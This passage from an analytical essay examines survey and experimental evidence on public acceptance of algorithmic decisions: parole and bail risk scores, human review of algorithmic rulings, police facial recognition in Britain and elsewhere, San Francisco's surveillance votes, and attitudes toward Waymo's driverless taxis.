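The label is right 60% of the time in both groups, but a law-abiding member of group A is more than three times as likely to receive it as a law-abiding member of the other group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, except in highly unusual circumstances, no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates. A court that adopts a score has to choose between these measures, even if no one says so. Someone in group A can therefore accept everything the company says about reliability and still find the score unfair.

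### What Americans thought of parole scores

A 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 US adults described a program that scores people up for parole by comparing them with others who have been convicted of crimes. The score is used to help decide whether to release them. The program was unacceptable to 56% of respondents, although 49% thought it would work and 50% thought it would be fair to the people up for parole. Only one in ten thought it would be very fair.

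Since 49 and 56 add up to 105, at least 5% must have thought the score would work and still objected to it. The minimum for the automated finance score was 22%. The true overlap may be larger in both cases. Still, doubts about performance could explain nearly all the opposition to parole scores, but not to finance scores.

Opponents' own explanations only partly fit this. About a quarter (26%) said that every person or case is different and that a program would struggle to account for those differences. Another quarter said that the system left no room for personal growth or might lack the best information. A 63-year-old woman wrote, "People can change, and data analysis can be wrong." Better data would address her second point, but it might not address the first if she thinks that prisoners deserve to be judged on what they have become rather than on what similar people did.

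Only 12% of opponents, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, mentioned the lack of human involvement. This objection is odd, because the score in the question only helped with the decision. These opponents may have imagined a machine deciding alone, or suspected that officials would simply follow the score. Some supporters also distinguished between helping with a decision and making it. Of the 42% who found the score acceptable, 13% said it was acceptable as just one part of the process.

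Black respondents were the most likely to call the score unfair to people up for parole (61%), followed by white (49%) and Hispanic (38%) respondents.

Later surveys in Switzerland and the United States have also asked about parole, but they worded their questions differently, so their results can't be compared with Pew's to show a trend. For example, if 42% of Americans accepted a score as advice and 27% accepted a machine that decides, a pollster who asked about advice in 2018 and about a deciding machine in 2026 would report a 15-point drop in acceptance, even if nobody had changed their mind. Replacing the word "score" with "AI" could also shift the answers, because respondents in 2026 might think of a chatbot.

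### A hearing before a machine

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to read about John Smith, a 25-year-old awaiting a legal decision. The decision always goes against him. Depending on the version, he is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, held in jail until trial on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow the reasoning. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.

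In the first study, 1,710 participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. This difference, called the human-AI fairness gap, was 0.58 points in the second study, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case. The researchers found no significant difference in the gap between cases where a person's freedom was at stake and cases where someone wanted their money back.

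Participants valued a hearing even when an algorithm made the decision. In the second study, having a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points, and reasoning that outsiders could follow raised them by 0.30. Together these roughly equal the gap in perceived fairness between human judges and algorithms, so an algorithm that offers both should seem about as fair as a human judge who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) similarly studies how giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

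However, the hearing and the clear reasoning helped human judges about as much as they helped the algorithm, so a human judge who offers both keeps the advantage. A government could close the gap this way only where its existing courts deny people hearings or explain their decisions badly. Some courts do, and a defendant there might reasonably prefer the algorithm.

To explain the gap, the researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough each decider was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether he would feel he had been able to make his case. In their statistical model, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and John's chance to speak for only 2%. If that is right, much of the gap could close through learning rather than habituation, because a good public record could persuade people that the machine gets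 cases right without changing their idea of fairness.

But the model assumes that no unmeasured attitude affects both the fairness ratings and the beliefs about accuracy, and nobody can verify this. Someone who dislikes the idea of a machine judge may rate the algorithm low on both. Participants had just read that the algorithm was very accurate, but many apparently did not believe it.

Not every experiment finds a gap in perceived fairness between humans and machines. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) reviews earlier studies, whose results are mixed. In a study of 600 people by Ric Simmons, participants thought bail decisions equally fair whether or not a computer program helped the judge. Theo Araujo and colleagues found that people rated algorithms as fairer than humans when the consequences were severe. How fair a machine seems also depends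 partly on which human it would replace. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had few Black members.

### How little review is enough

Courts that use risk scores still have a judge, so the most relevant comparison for them is between a judge working alone and one advised by a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described to participants four procedures for predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants thought the procedure was fairest when a machine supplied information and a human remained heavily involved, and least fair when the machine decided alone. They seemed to care little whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it.

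In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decisions were made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Participants saw the algorithm's decisions as less fair than the human's, but human review eliminated this gap, even when the scrutiny was minimal. An earlier version of the paper, summarised for a seminar by the Amsterdam research centre ACLE (2025), compared thorough and brief reviews and found that a brief one was enough. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study with 264 participants, also found that people viewed joint decisions much like human ones.

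The 2026 study warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed machine process look legitimate. If a state openly replaced its bail judges with software, many people would think the new system unfair. If it paid one magistrate to spend 30 seconds approving each of the software's decisions, the experiments suggest that people would rate the system about as fair as an ordinary court. A proper review might take 20 minutes and cost forty times as much, but it would win little extra approval. Public opinion would therefore give officials little reason to pay for a review that might catch mistakes.

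It is less clear why a brief review should reassure people. They may want someone to be answerable for the decision, however quickly that person made it. The magistrate's signature would then be enough, at least if she could lose her job over a bad decision. Or they may assume that a magistrate who can overrule the software will do so whenever it is wrong. Researchers could test this second explanation by telling participants that the magistrate had agreed with the software in 997 of her last 1,000 cases. If ratings then fell, approval of the hybrid procedure would turn out to rest on a mistake about how it works.

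Human review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. One possible explanation is that people who expect a judge to be biased against them are not much reassured to learn that the judge will check the algorithm's work.

One-off experiments like these can't show whether people get used to a practice over time. But they suggest that if judges spent a little less time per case every year, the public might keep rating the procedure as fair until the review was a formality, like the housing officer's approval of 400 rankings a day.

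### Whether scores change the judges

Judges who see risk scores every working day are the people most exposed to them. A score can change a judge's decisions without changing her standard. Suppose she jails defendants who she thinks have at least a 50% chance of reoffending. If a score raises her estimate for one man from 30% to 50%, she jails him under the same standard. Her standard changes only if seeing scores every day leads her to jail people with a 40% chance, because risk has come to matter more to her than a defendant's job, his family or the presumption of innocence.

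In a 2021 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that advice from a risk assessment led people to give risk more weight in their decisions. This is a problem for the argument that scores merely provide information, since it suggests that measuring one consideration can lead people to give less weight to others. But the participants were members of the public in a simulation, without established professional habits, and their decisions did not affect real defendants.

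Real judges seem to be harder to influence. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, covering 1,891 cases, judges who received the PSA's advice followed it 70% of the time, but they were no better or worse than judges without it at predicting who would reoffend. The researchers also detected no increase in the jailing of people who would have stayed out of trouble, which would be expected if the scores had made judges much more severe towards risky defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing.

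Virginia's record is more revealing because it covers a longer period. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), citing research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, reports that the state's judges changed their sentencing when the tool was introduced but later relied on it less. Habituation would have led them to rely on the score more as it became familiar. They may have learned its weaknesses, or merely lost interest once the reform was no longer new. Either way, they were still willing to disagree with it after years of exposure. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan describe inconsistent use of risk tools as a common problem among the people who are supposed to apply them.

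The judges were systematically more lenient towards young defendants than the tool recommended, and following it strictly would have lengthened young people's sentences relative to everyone else's. A risk score counts youth against a defendant because young people reoffend more, which is why the 22-year-old man's age counted two points against him. Many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, since a young person is less mature and has more time to reform. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle that disagreement, and judges in Virginia largely kept the older moral view after the tool was introduced.

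Stevenson and Doleac also found that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from the score, which suggests that racial prejudice persisted. A separate study of 62 bail judges found that only some of them improved on the algorithm's recommendations when they overruled it. The less successful ones often jailed people for having an address in another state, which predicts misconduct poorly. Anyone who defends human discretion on moral grounds has to accept that judges use it to act on prejudice as well as on moral judgment.

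Legal professionals' stated views of algorithms are a poor guide to how they use them. Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law enforcement or legal work in late 2022. Many expressed distrust of algorithms, but when predicting whether someone would reoffend, they adjusted their answers more after advice from an algorithm than after advice from their peers or an experienced judge. They gave an algorithm's advice on sentence length, where algorithms are less familiar, about as much weight as a judge's and less than a prosecutor's.

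Kennedy and colleagues suggest that working with algorithms may build trust in them, as has happened with autopilots. That is plausible, but a single survey can't show it, and the decline in Virginia is evidence against it. People can also rely on an algorithm's forecast while holding a firm view about who should decide. Kennedy and colleagues cite an earlier National Judicial College survey of 369 judges, in which 65% agreed that AI was useful against bias but "should never completely replace a judge's discretion". Barysė and Sarel found that legal professionals saw automation in carrying out decisions as less fair than other people did.

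### Places with and without scores

Most studies that compare courts with and without risk scores measure what happens to defendants. A review of 22 such studies found slightly fewer people in prison and slightly less reoffending where courts used the tools, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. After a 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, judges in rural areas changed their practice more than those in the rest of the state. These findings don't show whether residents changed their views about what a machine may decide.

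The opinion research above does not show whether deployment changes acceptance either. Pew compared racial groups and the experimenters compared procedures, but neither compared people whose local courts use scores with people whose courts do not. The United States would be a good place to make that comparison, because the choice to use scores is often local. In a Bureau of Justice Assistance survey of 43 states, the most common arrangement for bail tools, at 54%, was to leave the decision to local jurisdictions. Neighbouring counties can therefore share newspapers, employers and state laws but differ in whether they use a score.

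Researchers could put Pew's question to residents on both sides of such a county line. They would need to ask whether people know if their own court uses a score. They would also need answers from before the court adopted it, because residents of a county that adopts a score may already have been more comfortable with the idea.

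## Facial recognition and other surveillance

Surveillance exposes many people to machine decisions without their noticing. Someone who walks past a police camera van may never learn that software compared her face with those of wanted people and ruled her out, whereas a defendant usually finds out that a court has used a risk score. Research on surveillance also includes surveys that put the same questions to the public years apart, which research on risk scores lacks.

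### What the software decides

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to one made from another picture. Whoever runs the system chooses how close the two lists must be for the software to report a match.

At an airport e-gate, software compares a traveller's face with the photograph in her passport. If they match, the gate opens. Otherwise, an officer checks the passport. The machine decides under human oversight, and a wrong refusal usually delays the traveller by a few minutes.

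The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) describes three ways in which police in England and Wales use the software. In retrospective use, detectives search police images for a face similar to a suspect's in a picture, perhaps from a shop's camera. In live use, a camera scans everyone who passes and alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. In operator-initiated use, an officer who has stopped someone photographs them on a phone to check who they are.

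In all three, an officer decides what to do about a match, so a stop or an arrest is a human decision made with AI advice. But in live use, the software alone decides which passers-by officers can ignore. It can also flag the wrong people. Suppose 20,000 shoppers pass a van and ten are on the watchlist. If the software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand other shoppers, officers receive nine correct alerts and about 20 false ones. With a stricter setting, police would stop fewer innocent people but miss more wanted ones.

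### Acceptance use by use

In January 2025, the Home Office described these uses to 3,920 people in England and Wales and asked how acceptable each was. It asked separately about live use to find suspects and live use to find vulnerable people.

| Police use | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% |
| Live, to find vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% |
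| Live, to find suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| Operator-initiated | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% |

The Home Office's headline figure is that 88% of respondents find live searches for suspects acceptable, but this includes everyone who answered "sometimes". Only 59% found them always or usually acceptable.

People accepted operator-initiated use least, even though a human officer picks the person and the software only helps to establish a name. This is surprising if people mainly object to giving machines more to do. They may dislike an officer photographing them in the street more than a camera scanning a crowd. Unfamiliarity may also explain the result, since 34% had never heard of this use.

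Answers also depended on where the police would put the cameras. Of the respondents, 81% found live facial recognition acceptable at airports, 61% on high streets and in shopping centres, and 37% on residential streets. Similarly, 79% found it always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% in low-crime areas. Of the 306 people who had said that live searches for suspects were never acceptable, 54% then agreed that the police could use them for murder, and only 30% rejected them for every offence. Most people seem to weigh the intrusion against the seriousness of the crime, and some who say they object absolutely make exceptions when they consider particular cases.

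### The same questions two years apart

The best repeated British data come from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Their *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022. Respondents rated how beneficial they thought each use of AI would be and, separately, how much it concerned them. The second wave, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), surveyed 3,513 adults across the United Kingdom in October and November 2024. A later poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, described in TechRound's *Public don't trust tech companies, reports find*, was about regulation and does not extend the series.

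In the first wave, 87% thought facial recognition was beneficial at border control and 86% thought so for police use. The most common concerns about border control were job losses and unclear responsibility for mistakes, at 47% each, while the most common concern about police use was false accusations.

The second wave dropped border control but kept policing:

| Police facial recognition | 2022 | 2024 |
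|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat beneficial | 86% | 91% |
| Net benefit score | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Benefit: faster identification | 77% | 89% |
| Benefit: more accurate than professionals | 55% | 66% |
| Concern: police rely on it too heavily | 46% | 57% |
| Concern: it gathers and shares personal information | 38% | 56% |
| Concern: false accusations | 54% | 54% |

The researchers calculated the net benefit score by subtracting each person's level of concern from the level of benefit they saw, then averaging the results. The score fell slightly because concern grew, even though more people saw a benefit. In 2024, 91% thought police use of facial recognition was beneficial and 39% were concerned about it, so at least 30% held both views.

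Habituation should have made people less worried, and a backlash should have made them see fewer benefits, so neither explains these figures by itself. Learning could explain them if people had discovered more of the technology's uses and risks. The survey method could also explain them. Respondents ticked answers from lists, and most of the items in the table rose together, whether favourable or not. The second sample came from a different company's panel and may have included people who tick more boxes. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats differences between the waves as indications of change, not proof.

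Concern about other uses rose as well. The institute reports an increase for all six uses that appeared in both waves, but *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, by NatCen, which carried out the second wave, reports one for all of them except driverless cars. The largest increase was for software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, which concerned 44% in the first wave and 59% in the second. Only 19% had heard of this use in 2022 and 18% in 2024, so experience of such systems can hardly have caused the increase. It looks more like a change in how people felt about AI in general, applied to a use most of them were hearing about for the first time.

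Familiarity does not seem to increase support for facial recognition either. In the second wave, people who had already heard of a use of AI were generally more likely to think that its benefits outweighed their concerns, but police facial recognition and chatbots were exceptions. In the first wave, people who felt well informed about new technology were less favourable to facial recognition than those who did not. These comparisons between groups can't show how information affects a given person, but they don't support the expectation that objections will fade as people become better informed.

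Few Britons have had direct contact with police facial recognition. In 2022, 59% reported some experience of facial recognition at border control, and 12% reported any in policing. Campaigners won a Court of Appeal case against South Wales Police in 2020, but police use then spread. The Lead's *Facial recognition technology* reports that 13 forces had used live facial recognition by November 2025, but among people in the Home Office survey who knew that police used the technology, only 11% had seen or heard of it in their own area.

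### Has Britain got used to it?

EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, argues that people will come to accept police facial recognition, because new technologies cause alarm until their benefits become clear. It says that the head of Privacy International called a poster promoting London's cameras "acutely disturbing", but that two decades later people widely accepted CCTV as a means of solving crimes. It adds that campaigners also opposed airport e-gates, which travellers now regard as a privilege.

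Accepting one kind of camera doesn't necessarily lead people to accept another. In the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology June 2026* (2026), Londoners generally accepted CCTV and cameras that read number plates, and they worried little about drones. Even after decades of living with cameras, they treated live facial recognition as a separate matter. An ordinary camera records a crowd without identifying anyone in it, so someone can consistently accept being filmed and object to being identified.

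The apparent trend in British support for police facial recognition depends on which polls are compared. In October 2019, almost two in three Britons disagreed with police using AI such as facial recognition to identify suspects, according to The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019). In the same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* found that 49% supported its use in day-to-day policing with appropriate safeguards, and the Home Office cites a figure of about 70% from that survey for criminal investigations. The 64% support for police use in 2025 looks like a reversal of opinion when compared with the first result, but a slight decline when compared with the 70%.

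Researchers at the University of Reading asked the same questions about police use of facial recognition in 2020 and 2026. In both years, about 79% of respondents were comfortable with police using it to search for people on watchlists, and about 90% supported its use in criminal investigations. But the share who trusted the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a drop that large with samples of 1,107 and 1,001. The comparison is somewhat weaker because the first sample covered the whole United Kingdom, while the second, as Policing Insight notes, covered only England and Wales.

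People seem to have kept the same view of what the police may do, but become more doubtful that the police will do it properly. At any one time, people who trust the police more are still more likely to support facial recognition. In the Home Office survey, 81% of those who completely trusted the police supported it, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all. Better police conduct might therefore raise support among people who object to the police rather than the software.

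National averages also hide the views of people with more to fear from a false match. In the second Ada Lovelace wave, 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about police facial recognition. Results can differ again among people who choose to take part in a debate. Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland* reports that 49% of those who answered a survey were comfortable with live use and 48% were uncomfortable, though the police said a decision would need formal polling first.

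Ministers have treated public support as conditional. In Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, 64% supported the government's plan to increase the number of live facial recognition vans from ten to 50, and 17% opposed it. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced legal safeguards and an independent watchdog. This fits growing public demand for regulation. The share of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI had risen from 62% in the first Ada Lovelace wave to 72% in the second.

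### Other countries

Americans' acceptance of facial recognition also depends on how it is used. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 59% thought it acceptable for law enforcement to use facial recognition to assess security threats in public spaces, but only 15% thought it acceptable for advertisers to use it to see how people respond to their displays. When Pew asked in November 2021 whether widespread police use would be good or bad for society, 46% said good, 27% said bad and 27% were unsure. The two questions differ too much to tell whether support for police use fell.

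*Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) compared online survey results from China, Germany, Britain and the United States. In a sample of about 6,500 people, 67% accepted facial recognition in China, 47% in the United States and 38% in Germany, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* Acceptance in Britain was between the Chinese and German levels. People in all four countries associated the technology more with convenience and security than with control by the state.

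The survey can't show whether people in China accept facial recognition because they live with so much of it. Acceptance may have made it easier for the government to install the cameras, or acceptance and widespread use may have a common cause, such as greater confidence in the state. Respondents in China might also hesitate to criticise official technology, even online. In *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, a later article on three digital technologies, Kostka (2023) argues that studies of public acceptance have overlooked a small but significant group of doubters.

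### San Francisco's two votes

San Francisco appears to have become more accepting of police surveillance. In May 2019, its Board of Supervisors voted eight to one to ban police and other city departments from using facial recognition, the first such ban in a major American city. The same ordinance required departments to get the board's approval before acquiring other surveillance technology. In March 2024, about 54% of voters approved Proposition E, which allowed police to use drones and install public cameras with less oversight, and to try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before the board approved a policy for it.

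Nine elected supervisors made the 2019 decision, and the residents who voted in a primary election made the 2024 one. A public vote in 2019 could have gone the same way. Besides surveillance, Proposition E loosened the rules on car chases and reduced the paperwork officers had to complete after using force. The ballot had no separate question on whether police should use facial recognition. Voters had to accept or reject the whole measure, so someone who wanted more car chases but disliked cameras could not support one without the other.

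The result shows that most of those who voted were willing to give the police more surveillance powers, in a city known for guarding against them. But their moral standards may not have changed. The campaign was largely about crime, and the Home Office survey suggests that crime strongly affects whether people accept the technology. Live facial recognition was always or usually acceptable to more than twice as many people in high-crime areas as in low-crime ones. A resident who had always believed that serious crime justifies surveillance could have opposed it in 2019 and supported it in 2024 because she had come to think crime was out of control. If she later decided that the streets were safe, she would want the powers withdrawn on the same principle.

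Getting used to police facial recognition is an unlikely cause, because the ban had kept it from becoming an ordinary part of policing. To find out whether standards had changed, researchers would have had to ask the same residents in both years about the same powers and the same level of crime.

### Acceptance or resignation

Steady or rising approval may also reflect resignation. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow developed this idea for commercial surveillance in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019). In their account, people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to, so giving up is a reasonable response. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example by writing privacy policies that few customers can understand. A company can then cite the customers who click "agree" as evidence that people don't mind.

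Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper had measured resignation in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a survey of 1,506 American internet users. They classed 58% as resigned because these people agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. The survey is good evidence that people can give up their data without approving of the exchange. It is weaker evidence that they think marketers do wrong by collecting it, since someone may want more control over her data without believing that. The survey also concerned shops and websites, which are easier to avoid than a police camera outside the only railway station in town.

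The evidence on police surveillance is mixed. In the Home Office survey, 67% said that live facial recognition in a public area would not affect whether they went there. A person might give that answer because she approves, because she doesn't care, or because she has to go there anyway. In the first Ada Lovelace wave, few respondents answered "don't know" when asked how concerned they were, and the researchers took this as a sign that there was little resignation. This is doubtful because a resigned person can know how concerned she is. In the second wave, half the respondents felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, as one would expect of people who had given up hope of influencing those decisions.

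The growing demand for regulation is evidence against resignation, because people who think resistance is pointless have little reason to ask for new laws. The Home Office also asked whether police use was acceptable, and a resigned person could have answered no. Resignation therefore explains why people walk past facial recognition vans better than it explains why 59% call live searches for suspects always or usually acceptable. Some of those people may have come to approve after finding they had no choice, which would be an adaptive preference rather than resignation.

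Three questions would separate most cases:

| | Is the practice permissible? | If your vote decided, would you end it? | Could objecting change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | No | Yes or no |
| Resignation | No | Yes | No |
| Active opposition | No | Yes | Yes |

Researchers could add an experiment in which they tell half the respondents that the council will decide next month whether to keep the cameras and will consider residents' views, and tell the other half that the cameras will stay whatever anyone says. If the second group were less willing to complain but just as likely to call the cameras wrong, they would be resigned. If they were more likely to call the cameras permissible, they would be rationalising, as people seem to have done when Laurin asked them about smoking restrictions and water bottles.

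### When the meaning of privacy changes

These questions assume that respondents mean the same thing by a word such as "privacy" from one year to the next. *Ethics from Within* (2019), by Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, studies how a device can change that meaning, using the example of Google Glass, a small computer worn like glasses, with a camera that could film whatever the wearer was looking at. Google released it to a limited group of testers in 2013 and stopped selling the consumer version in 2015. Kudina and Verbeek analysed YouTube comments in which people argued about what privacy in public could mean once any passer-by's glasses might be recording.

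Few of those people had used the device, so the study shows that hearing about a technology can be enough to make people rethink a value. Before Glass, someone might have thought that she gave up her privacy when she stepped into the street, because anyone could see her. The prospect of a stranger filming her over lunch could lead her to distinguish being seen from being recorded, and to claim a right not to be recorded that she had never needed to state. The same debate could lead someone else to conclude that, because of phones and security cameras, people could already no longer expect not to be recorded in public. Website comments are evidence that people draw such distinctions, but not of how many do or whether they still do years later.

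A change in what people mean by privacy, like a looser idea of what counts as a human decision, could mislead a pollster who asks the same question every year. If people came to think of privacy as control over where their images go rather than freedom from being filmed, more of them would say that police cameras don't violate it, even if they had become stricter about what the police may do with the images. Concern about police systems gathering and sharing personal information rose from 38% to 56%, which could reflect such a change or just more worry about an old problem.

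## Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are hard to miss, unlike facial recognition, which often goes unnoticed. Americans in some cities have shared the road with driverless taxis for years, while others have only read about them, so researchers can compare opinion between cities as well as over time.

The dominant American operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. In September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in Denver (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). In California alone, passengers took 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles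 Are Piling Up*, 2026).

Driverless taxis steer, brake and give way without a person checking each decision, so they are close to the level of AI alone. But Waymo's remote staff sometimes help a car, about four times per 100 rides by Hubbard's figures.

### San Francisco in 2023 and 2025

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares two polls of San Francisco voters that show the clearest rise in acceptance. Both asked whether voters supported or opposed "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and to carry passengers. Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29% and strong opposition from 35% to 16%. The second poll had 802 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so sampling error can't explain the change.

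GrowSF is a local political advocacy group that is openly enthusiastic about Waymo. It named FM3 as the pollster for the 2025 survey but did not say who paid for it. The survey question seems neutral.

The first poll was taken when driverless cars were already on the streets, so it did not measure opinion before deployment. A month earlier, state regulators had allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for rides at any hour. By the second poll, Cruise was no longer running driverless taxis. A voter could have opposed driverless taxis in 2023 because some of them blocked emergency vehicles, and supported them in 2025 because Waymo's cars performed better, without changing her standard for what was acceptable.

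GrowSF may be right that real-world performance won over the most vocal critics, but two separate samples can't show who changed their minds.

In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, which the trade magazine Mass Transit reprinted, 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. The 42% figure is not evidence that support fell from 67%, because the Chronicle asked for an overall verdict and offered a middle answer. Someone with mixed feelings about the cars can still think that the city should allow them.

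### Places with less exposure

Other polls have asked about permission in places where driverless taxis are rarer or absent:

| Place and date | Driverless taxis in service? | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, September 2023 | Yes | 44% | 51% |
| San Francisco, July 2025 | Yes, on a larger scale | 67% | 29% |
| Great Britain, January 2026 | No | 20% | 62% |
| United States, May 2026 | In some cities | 31% | 51% |
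| Toronto, November 2026 | No, only tests | 36% | 51% |

The British figures come from YouGov (2026), which asked 5,168 adults whether "fully driverless cars" should be allowed on British roads. The American figures come from YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), which asked 1,112 adults about allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town. The questions differ too much for exact comparison, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the 36-point gap between San Francisco and the United States as a whole. Some of that gap may predate the taxis, since San Francisco was already more favourable in 2023 than the whole country was in 2026.

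The Toronto poll also shows how much the level of delegation matters. Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, reports that 64% of 1,000 residents supported Waymo's tests with a human driver on board, but only 36% supported paid rides without one. The presence of a human driver therefore seems to determine whether more than a quarter of residents find the practice acceptable.

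A lower price also made people more willing to take a Waymo. If a Waymo cost the same as a car with a driver and arrived at the same time, 15% would take it, and 27% would if it were $5 cheaper. The people who would switch for $5 probably preferred a human driver but had no moral objection to a driverless car.

National opinion has not followed San Francisco's. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) surveyed licensed drivers who knew at least something about vehicle automation each year and found that their comfort with fully automated taxis declined over those six years. The contrast with San Francisco suggests that living among the cars affects people differently from hearing about them, although being comfortable with driverless taxis is different from thinking they should be allowed.

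Early evidence from other cities Waymo serves is less encouraging for the company. In Los Angeles County, a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents found that 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year and only 9% thought them safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey (MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). In Denver, a poll of 400 likely voters just before the launch found that 58% were unlikely to ride in one, 32% were likely to, and 10% already had, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). If the same pollster repeated the question after a year of service, the results could be compared with this poll. San Francisco has no such measurement from before its launch.

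### Riders and everyone else

In surveys, people who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 5% had ridden in one. Of these riders, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5% of non-riders (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) used a looser definition of comfort in a survey of 8,567 adults from the same period, and found that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would be comfortable riding alone.

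Riders in the second survey were much more likely to be young, rich and highly educated. These groups were more comfortable with driverless cars anyway, so the riders' greater comfort may not mean that a ride changes people's minds.

Self-selection alone could explain the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders in that survey. About 25% of all adults felt comfortable, while 7% had ridden and 72% of those riders felt comfortable, so comfortable riders made up about 5% of adults. The figures would be the same if riding had changed nobody's mind, but a fifth of comfortable adults and just under 3% of everyone else had tried a driverless car. That is quite believable for a new service that charges money, so the gap does not by itself show that riding has any effect.

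The market research company J.D. Power surveyed riders, whom it described as "new-tech adopters," and reported that 47% had gained trust during a ride (JD Power, 2023). According to AutoInformed, another 51% had kept an already high level of trust and 2% had lost some. If riders remembered correctly, both explanations are partly right, since about half already had high trust and nearly half became more trusting.

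A year later, the company also surveyed people who lived in cities with driverless taxis but had never used one. JD Power (2024) found that 34% of them were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 76% of riders and 20% of non-riders nationally. Seeing the cars every day may have reassured the non-riders in those cities. Riding can't explain why they were more confident than non-riders nationally. Neither can the self-selection of riders, which would have lowered the 34% figure by removing many of the keenest people from the group.

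This comparison is limited because the served cities were all big ones (Dallas, Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Automotive Dive), and big cities differ from the rest of the country. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) found that 31% of big-city residents said they would be very likely to try a driverless taxi, against 14% or fewer in suburbs, small cities, towns and the countryside. The served cities should instead be compared with similar cities that had no service.

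### Have people noticed that the cars are safe?

Another possibility is that attitudes improved because the cars got better. Axios reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people report to police than human drivers, and that Waymo's own research found 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries. San Francisco's former transport chief, Jeffrey Tumlin, told the Chronicle that he has long questioned such comparisons, and pointed out that the cars add to traffic by driving around empty.

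On any given day, riders and non-riders are judging the same cars, so better performance can't explain why they disagree. It could explain San Francisco's shift over two years, but only if residents noticed the improvement, as some did. Of the 539 supporters who gave a reason in the 2025 poll, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers.

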